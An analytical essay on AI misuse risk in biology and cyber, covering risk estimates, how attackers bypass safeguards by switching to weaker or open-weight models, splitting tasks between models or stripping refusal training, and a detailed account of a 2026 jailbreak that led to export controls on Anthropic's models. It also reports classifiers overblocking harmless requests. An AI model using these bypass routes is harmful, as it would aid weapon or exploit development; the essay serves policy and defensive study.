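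In a 2025 GovAI report, Luca Righetti tried to estimate the risk using historical cases, interviews and forecasts. Righetti considered a future AI system that would let an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and would also help them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

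The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than 80-fold difference. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is close to Righetti's estimate, but they were judging the same scenario with the same limited evidence, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate much more certain.

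Righetti also let the number of attempts vary. He expected AI help to double the share of capable science graduates who would attempt an attack in a given year.

His figures leave out safeguards, but Clymer and colleagues' method could estimate their effect. If safeguards prevented 62% of the 12,000 extra deaths a year, as in the invented example, about 4,500 would remain. A large percentage reduction can therefore still leave a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

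Capability tests don't provide the success curves directly either. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as a sign that stronger safeguards were needed. But every plan contained critical errors, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. Anthropic says it is hard to infer from such results how much Claude would help with a real project lasting months.

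### Risk estimates in 2026

Researchers now broadly agree on what form a combined risk estimate should take. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) proposes that companies base their misuse limits on expected harm, so that outsiders can compare the limits. It divides each threat into scenarios and separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds. For biology, it concludes that there is too little evidence to set a numerical limit.

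There is more evidence on cyberattacks, but the numbers are still rough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

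Anthropic's February report is a real developer's argument with much the same structure as the safety case. It describes the attackers, lists the safeguards, considers how someone might get around them and explains what would change the company's conclusion. Anthropic says it had learned of no public universal jailbreak for its strongest biology safeguards since May 2025, although more than 100 people a month had taken part in its bug bounty. The company relies mainly on classifiers and had given offline monitoring lower priority because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on.

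For known chemical and biological weapons, it concludes that the risk from its models is "very low but not negligible". The report doesn't convert this into an expected number of attacks or deaths, so readers can't check it against a threshold or compare it exactly with another company's assessment. A verbal rating may be more honest than a precise number based on guesses, but readers are less likely to notice if the company's idea of "very low" changes.

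Anthropic's August report does give probabilities for a different threat, in which a well-resourced group develops a novel weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that each such group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

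Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and objects to treating the top of the range as a safe upper limit. Anthropic's February report cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist, so a 10% limit on the chance of a serious attempt looks low for at least some groups. If that chance were 50% and the other high figures stayed the same, the overall risk would be 1 in 10 per decade instead of 1 in 50.

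## What if the attacker can use another model?

A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe covers a single developer's assistant. If breaking the assistant's safeguards would take a novice three months, the novice could instead switch to a hosted model with weaker safeguards, run an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, or divide the work between several models.

### Where the developer loses control

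Switching between hosted models can save an attacker a lot of money, since FAR.AI's cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as a race in which the attacker tries one model after another until one breaks, the attacker settles for something less severe, or security staff notice the attempts.

Each developer sees only the attacker's attempts on its own model. Suppose an attacker tries three services, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. But if the companies don't warn each other, only the one whose model breaks can stop the attacker, and its chance of noticing is still 50%.

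AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer can't see their requests, ban them, update their copy or take it back. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

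FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, yet low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One publicly known weakness had carried over unpatched from the previous model.

Some open-weight models do better on such tests, but that offers little protection against an attacker who runs the model privately. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak, but never refused to build working attacks on software when the task wasn't framed as openly malicious. CAISI warns that its results cover only attacks made through prompts, and that people who host the model themselves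 can get around its safeguards regardless of its test results.

An attacker can also split a job between models, giving each the part it will do. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that didn't could be used together to complete harmful tasks that neither managed alone. The stronger model might handle a difficult technical step that looks innocent, while the weaker one handles the part that reveals the purpose. The stronger model's refusal rate wouldn't measure this risk, because that model never receives a request it ought to refuse.

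### When one developer's safeguards matter

Some people conclude that the risk depends on the least protected model that can do the job, so a high jailbreak-resistance score for one developer changes little. Others conclude that protection still matters wherever the best-protected models can do things that other models can't.

A simple formula shows when each is right. Let S be an attacker's chance of success with the strongest model, W their chance with the best model they can use freely, and q the chance that they can jailbreak the strongest model. If they fall back on the other model when the jailbreak fails, their overall chance of success is

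q × S + (1 − q) × W.

If better safeguards reduce q from q₁ to q₂, the attacker's chance falls by (q₁ − q₂) × (S − W), so the benefit depends on the gap between the two models. The next table uses invented numbers, with S set at 6%.

| Chance of jailbreaking the strongest model | Overall chance if W is 1% | If W is 3% | If W is 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.75% |
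| 10% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 5.55% |
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 5.5% |

Perfect safeguards on the strongest model remove five-sixths of the risk if the freely available model is far behind, but only a twelfth if it has nearly caught up. The W in each column heading assumes that the attacker uses the weaker model alone. An attacker who can divide the work between models has a higher W, so the safeguards remove even less of the risk.

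### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so the lag behind companies' internal models may be larger.

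AISI measured hacking ability separately. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and a model released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched.

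Measuring a lag in months can obscure a large difference in what an attacker could do. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs Chrome's web code. That score came entirely from partial progress. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Safeguards on the closed models therefore mattered a great deal for an attacker who needed to run arbitrary code.

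Another result in the same assessment supports the weakest-model argument. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed them in six and seven. At Kimi K3's rate, ten independent runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real one might not allow ten tries.

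In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, so the restriction kept this ability out of general circulation for less than five months. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

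Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside testers also rate GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight hacking model they have measured. They don't think it has caught up with the leading models. Barry puts the lag at 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

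In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3's ability to attack real software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work, although the team had described it as a security exercise.

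Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. So in October 2026, a closed model's safeguards did little to limit an attacker's ability to attack Firefox this way, but they may still have protected Chrome users. That could change quickly, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out days later, might be better at this work, as Ament and colleagues noted.

### The gap in biology

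There is less evidence on biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested.

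Open-weight models seem closer to the frontier on scientific knowledge than on hacking. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 74% on hard science problems, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking challenges, the scores were 32% and 71%. But the science problems don't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. If overall ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, anyone with enough computing power can now privately run a model at least as good as the mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial. Those models didn't measurably help novices finish the core tasks. Newer closed models seem to give better advice, and their safeguards help keep it from attackers until an open-weight model can give equally good advice.

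A delay of several months is more useful in cybersecurity than in biology. Organisations that Anthropic trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and each one they fix is useless to an attacker who later gets a similarly capable model. Nobody can remove people's vulnerability to a known virus in the same way. Once an open-weight model can guide a novice through the work, it will make little difference to that novice if every hosted model refuses. The weakest-model argument therefore looks likely to hold eventually for any fixed biological threat, unless vaccines, screening or other defences improve in the meantime.

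### A minimum standard for safeguards

If attackers look for the least protected model, one response is to strengthen that model's safeguards. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, developers should block a list of common jailbreaks, and combinations of them, well enough that none reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues argue that setting a minimum is much easier than deciding how much protection is enough. They include only attacks that some developers already resist with publicly described defences, so a company that fails can't reasonably say the standard is impossible to meet. Governments could require companies that sell to the public sector to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

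The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, so an expert could still jailbreak a passing model within hours. FAR.AI says clearly that passing doesn't make a model secure, but a buyer or minister may hear "meets the standard" and assume the model is secure.

Open-weight models are harder to protect. FAR.AI tested only closed models on their developers' services, and most of the defences it recommends are filters and monitors that a host has to run. Z.ai or DeepSeek could meet the standard on its own website while the downloadable version of the same model failed it. By the formula above, fixing a weak hosted model reduces the risk only to the extent that the model is more useful to the attacker than the best open-weight one. Fixing it could still be worthwhile, since the fixes are known and hosted models are often more capable.

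### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could instead leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, as Greenblatt proposed for biology in 2024. This is one of the few safeguards that could still work after an attacker downloads the model. Reversing the model's refusal training gives the attacker access to information from its training data, but the attacker has to supply any information the model wasn't trained on.

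Attackers can fill gaps in a model's knowledge by giving it scientific papers to read, connecting it to the internet or training it further. OpenAI tried the last two on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. A developer that filtered its training data would need to run the same kind of test before relying on the gap in the model's knowledge. A novice might not know which papers to supply, so filtering may still work better against novices than against experts.

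Filtering also makes the model worse for people with good reasons to ask, such as vaccine researchers, who need much of the same virology. It seems least suited to preventing hacking, since a model that can repair software can usually find ways to break it. And one developer's filtering does nothing about a competitor's open-weight model that was trained on the unfiltered data.

### Limits on releasing weights

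Developers or governments could also withhold the weights of models that pass some threshold of danger. To check whether a model passes it, a developer can train the model as an attacker might and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners access first. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after release. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but defenders had months with Mythos Preview.

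Limits on open-weight models would have drawbacks. These models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and study it in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. They can also help defenders when the safeguards on other models hinder their work. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after getting refusals from leading American models.

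Some people think the danger is exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, because little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is more nervous and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. Lambert also notes that the Firefox attack works only if victims visit the attacker's page, so an attacker needs more than a working exploit. The disclosures don't settle whether the danger is exaggerated, since defenders report flaws too.

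A limit in one country may achieve little. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American ban would leave attackers with the stronger model. Developers can also argue that a new release adds hardly any risk because similar weights are already public. Each developer may be right, but if ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%. A threshold based on total risk would avoid this, but somebody would have to set it before clear evidence of harm appeared, because developers can't recall weights once they've released them.

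### Defences outside AI

Some defences work whichever model the attacker used. In cybersecurity, the obvious one is fixing software faster. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and that they get those fixes to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built its attacks in less than two days. Faster releases also can't protect a hospital or factory that takes months to install them.

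In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they order. A novice using a perfect jailbreak or an open-weight model that never refuses would still have to get an order past those checks. In February 2026, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan biosecurity bill. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called it the most significant recent policy development in the field.

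Screening isn't fully independent of AI, though. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra can help people get past these checks when its biological safeguards are off, so a similarly capable open-weight model could weaken the defence meant to make up for it. Screening also doesn't stop attacks that don't need made-to-order DNA, and attackers turned away by one supplier can try another, just as they can switch models. Governments can at least require every supplier in their country to screen, and DNA from abroad has to arrive in a parcel that customs officers can stop.

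## What happened when one jailbreak took a model offline?

A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, but it can't recall an open-weight one. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak researchers had found. Officials treated one working jailbreak as reason enough to act, while Anthropic argued that they should judge the model by all its defences together.

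### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5 had near-perfect jailbreak resistance scores. One outside partner had sent it harmful single-message cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it had complied with none. Testers had also attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

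On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials, who spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

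The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown calls the use of such a letter for AI models unprecedented. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

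The order covered every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

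### What the jailbreak obtained

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker practically no uplift and would probably rank at the bottom of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published soon afterwards.

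Anthropic's first public account had made the finding sound milder. On 12 June the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It didn't mention exploit code until its account of 30 June. Anthropic may not have had the full evidence on the first day, since it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

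### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the technique had reached only material that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. If a safety classifier drew the line exactly where harm begins, any small misjudgement could let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore draws it well short of that point, so that Fable 5 answers only requests that look clearly safe. The requests between the line and the start of real harm make up the safety margin. Anthropic knowingly blocks these requests, although most of them are innocent.

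Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, real harm begins at 70, and the developer blocks everything above 50. A jailbreak that lowers each score by 10 points would let through a request scoring 55, which is probably harmless, but a request scoring 75 would drop to 65 and stay blocked. The attacker would need to lower that score by at least 25 points to get the request through. If the developer blocked only requests above 70, the 10-point jailbreak would be enough.

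Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the margin, or slightly beyond it into ambiguous requests. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones both go past the margin and unlock clearly harmful behaviour, but universal ones unlock more of it. In Anthropic's view, all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor. It had expected many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

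The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier Anthropic model, and users noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* cited the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. A larger margin also leads to more minor jailbreaks, because there are more harmless requests to unblock. A very cautious developer could therefore look worse on a simple count of successful jailbreaks than one that had never blocked those requests.

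After the return, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are meant to recognise:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
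| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category. The exploit code is harder to place, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By task type, at least one answer seems to have gone beyond the margin. Anthropic could still call the jailbreak minor because weaker models could write the same code, but that means judging the answer by how much it helps an attacker rather than by which rule it broke. That seems a better test of catastrophic risk, though it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

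The two sides of such an argument can easily end up arguing about different things. In the week of the launch, a hacker had claimed a different jailbreak of Fable 5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks wrote that the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

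The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic says its officials told the government that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. If Anthropic believed this, it had little reason to withdraw its main product. Government officials evidently saw this position as complacency. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

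Anthropic probably couldn't have fixed the jailbreak on Friday afternoon, because installing a new classifier can take it days. Only withdrawing the model would have met a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could still have promised a fix within days, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it did or whether that would have satisfied anyone.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that Anthropic describes as better at hacking than any other, and little except safeguards keeps the public from using that ability. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This would explain why the order named only Anthropic's models, even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. A serious flaw in a weaker model's safeguards may matter less than a small flaw in those of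 a stronger model.

Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They worried about what the next jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address that worry because it covers only what this jailbreak unlocked.

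In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was suing the Pentagon at the time over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, though he accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be warranted.

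### What outside experts thought

Anthropic sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says she was apparently the only outside expert who had read the paper. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 wrote fixes, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

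Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. People who protect software need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she argues that Anthropic can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. But the same output can help an attacker. Moussouris told the *Washington Examiner* (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that someone could turn the test scripts into demonstration attack code in several stages, and that the researchers had been trying to reach the abilities of the underlying Mythos model. She also said that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

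More than 100 security professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the effort. The signers argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that removing them would hurt defenders while attackers carried on with other tools.

Many experienced people signed the letter, which is good evidence that the shutdown hurt defenders. Their signatures are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because, as Moussouris acknowledges, her colleagues hadn't read the paper. The signatories and Anthropic wanted the same outcome, but for partly incompatible reasons. The signatories go further than Anthropic by claiming that the models aren't unique. Anthropic's position is that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, but that the jailbreak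 didn't reach those abilities.

Not everyone thought the government had overreacted. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive gives the administration some benefit of the doubt because it was acting on urgent information from Amazon, which had financial reasons to favour Anthropic. mtslive is more critical of Amazon's security team, whose example didn't seem to mtslive to show much familiarity with what AI models can do in cybersecurity.

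### The settlement and the 99% figure

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards the model had when the government forced it offline.

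Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that Anthropic would look for security risks and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

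The 99% is an average over attempts with one known technique. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of it, and in the 2024 experiment on rapid response, retraining worked much less well against altered attacks than against the original types. The 99% is even weaker evidence about techniques unrelated to Amazon's. 0DIN, a company that pays people for jailbreaks, ran its collection against Fable 5 and found that 11 worked at launch, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. A perfect block on Amazon's technique could leave all 11 working, though some of them may be as minor as Amazon's, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks are common.

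For the flaws in Amazon's report, the block may not stop an attacker from getting an answer. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which matched Fable 5 on these tasks in Anthropic's own tests, so the attacker gets similar help unless Opus 4.8's safeguards intervene. The new classifier is more useful against someone using the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Ordinary programmers so outnumber attackers that even a low rate of false alarms can block many harmless requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests to repair code, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the others would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

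Moussouris thinks these false alarms confirm her original warning. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objects that defenders now get a weaker model for everyday work, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. When she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, her point was that a fix would weaken the model for defence. A block rate of over 99% doesn't refute that, and Anthropic's admission about routine coding partly supports it.

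### How much can one failure reveal?

The case supports one premise of the critics' argument, that good test results don't rule out a jailbreak. Fable 5 had excellent scores and had withstood thousands of hours of testing, yet someone found a jailbreak within three days. Anthropic had predicted that people would find jailbreaks, so neither side disputes that the safeguards can be bypassed.

What Amazon obtained does not support the premise that one success is enough for a catastrophe. The shutdown made sense on safety grounds only if the minor jailbreak was a sign that a serious one was within reach. How strong a sign it was depends on how often minor jailbreaks also get past strong safeguards.

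Suppose an official thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak enough for attackers to find a serious jailbreak. Suppose researchers would find a minor one within three days 95% of the time if the safeguards were weak, and 80% of the time if they were strong. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance that they are weak is

(10% × 95%) ÷ (10% × 95% + 90% × 80%) ≈ 12%.

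Amazon's report should then have barely changed the official's mind. If strong safeguards had a minor jailbreak only 20% of the time, the answer would be about 35%, and a pause would look much more reasonable.

The evidence favours something closer to the first calculation. Fable 5's unusually large margin made minor jailbreaks easy to find, and 0DIN's count suggests that a few known techniques work even on a model that resists most of them. A cautious official who considers a 12% chance of exposing Mythos-level hacking ability too high would have to say the same of 10%. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the release in advance and hadn't objected.

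Anthropic wanted instead to judge the model by its defences as a whole. It aimed to keep easily found jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and use monitoring to catch whatever got through. It had begun requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. The company warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That follows if every model has narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes. However, the government said it was applying the standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above.

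The June events barely tested those other defences. The government learned of the jailbreak because friendly researchers reported it, which a real attacker would not have done, and none of the published accounts mentions Anthropic's monitors detecting the researchers' work. The time it took to fix the jailbreak isn't very informative either. Anthropic announced the classifier 18 days after the order, longer than it had once estimated many fixes would take, but that period included negotiations and government testing, and nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime.

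### After the return

FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July. This is evidence that Amazon's technique had not exposed a general failure of the safeguards, but the new classifier was already in place by then, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have performed.

Anthropic later relaxed a different part of the safety margin by retuning Fable 5's biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless questions than it did at launch.

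The order also affected other companies. On the same day that the government partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said it had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would first offer it to a small group of vetted partners. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government first. A developer now has a reason to widen its safety margin even if the extra blocking prevents no harm, because a minor jailbreak could cost it weeks of sales.

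Those tools work only on companies within the government's reach. When the controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, asked how the administration would deal with equally dangerous Chinese models that had weaker safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.
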